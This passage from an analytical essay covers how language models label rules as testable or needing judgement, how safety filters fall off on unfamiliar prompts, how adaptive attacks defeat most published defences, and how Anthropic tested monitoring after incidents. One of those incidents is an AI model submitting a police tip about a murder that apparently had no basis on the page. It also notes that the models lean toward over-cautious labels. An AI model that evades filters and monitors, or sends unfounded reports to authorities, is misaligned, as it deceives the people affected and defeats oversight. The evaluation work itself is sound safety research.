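Clearer instructions didn't solve the sorting problem. Rhodes gave the models a longer guide with a step-by-step procedure and eight worked examples. On the EU AI Act, the share of conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But across the legal text, where the guide turned disagreement into agreement, the models were right only 58% of the time. Labelling all those conditions testable would have been right 75% of the time. Nearly all the new mistakes were on the cautious side. When the guide used eight different but equally correct examples, the models were right 76% of the time instead of 58%.

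### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's remedy is to treat unanimous agreement as a nomination only. A model then writes the check that the condition seems to require, and the check has to pass four tests:

1. It can't simply hand the whole question back to a model, as a check with the single field "the agent gave bad advice" would.
2. It reads only fields that the agent can't write, such as a log kept by the server.
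3. Its verdict changes for some change in the value of a field.
4. Its verdict stays the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.

If the check fails a test, crashes or lacks a field it needs, the condition goes to a judge. The second test is the most valuable for an agent because it rejects the consent check that all the models accepted, and it doesn't depend on another model's verdict. Rhodes first tried accepting a check if its verdicts matched those of a reference model, but this did little to identify which conditions were really testable, since a check can accurately copy a judge's mistakes.

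The results are modest. On the agent's rules, the four tests rejected five of the seven wrong nominations, but they also rejected at least half of the 34 right ones. Of the 20 conditions in the final set, 17 (85%) were right, compared with 83% for unanimous agreement alone. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be chance. A company would make fewer mistakes mainly because it automated fewer conditions. A check can also pass while covering only part of its condition. In one case, a requirement had three clauses and the check tested one.

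The reference labels are another weakness. For the legal text, a language model assigned them without seeing the answers of the four models in the study. For the agent's rules, they came from a field in the rule-set that recorded how to grade each rule. Rhodes counts 24 of these conditions as needing judgement, but 20 of them were labelled "both". Including those 20 is reasonable for safety, since a fixed test alone would miss part of such a rule, but the 83% depends on that choice. If "both" counted as testable, Claude Opus would have made only one dangerous mistake, so at least 40 of the 41 unanimous labels would be right.

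A person also sorted 53 of the FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. The models again disagreed a lot on these, but all four leaned toward caution. The four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may sort the rules better. Rhodes also tried a small model trained to reason before it answers, and it made the dangerous mistake on 92% of the agent's judgement conditions.

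### Safety filters on unfamiliar requests

Developers can also train a filter on examples of harmful requests, hoping it will recognise ones nobody has listed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such filters on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, classifying 85.3% correctly, but it was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% of the new ones.

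The overall score looks good because, by these figures, only about one prompt in ten was new. If half had been new, the score would have been about 62%. Some of the public prompts may have been in the filter's training data, or the new prompts may have been harder. Another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, scored only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts, so a large drop isn't inevitable. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would have chosen the filter with the large drop.

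Attackers make the problem worse, because they can keep changing a request until it gets through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, including trained filters. The developers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks in their own tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

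A filter trained to recognise threats or instructions for weapons would probably not have flagged the police tip, because it was neither an attack nor obviously harmful, and offering to help solve a murder is normally a good thing to do. To detect the problem, a filter would need information showing that the writer was an AI model, that the page contained no description and that the form was real.

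Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its report when it tested them on those cases. This test is necessary, but like a public benchmark, it covers cases the developers already knew the tools had to catch. A harder test would be to build the tools from three of the report's four categories of behaviour and measure how much of the fourth they block. Anthropic plans to keep live internet access off in its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A good result on the omitted category would be much better evidence of that than a perfect score on the known cases.
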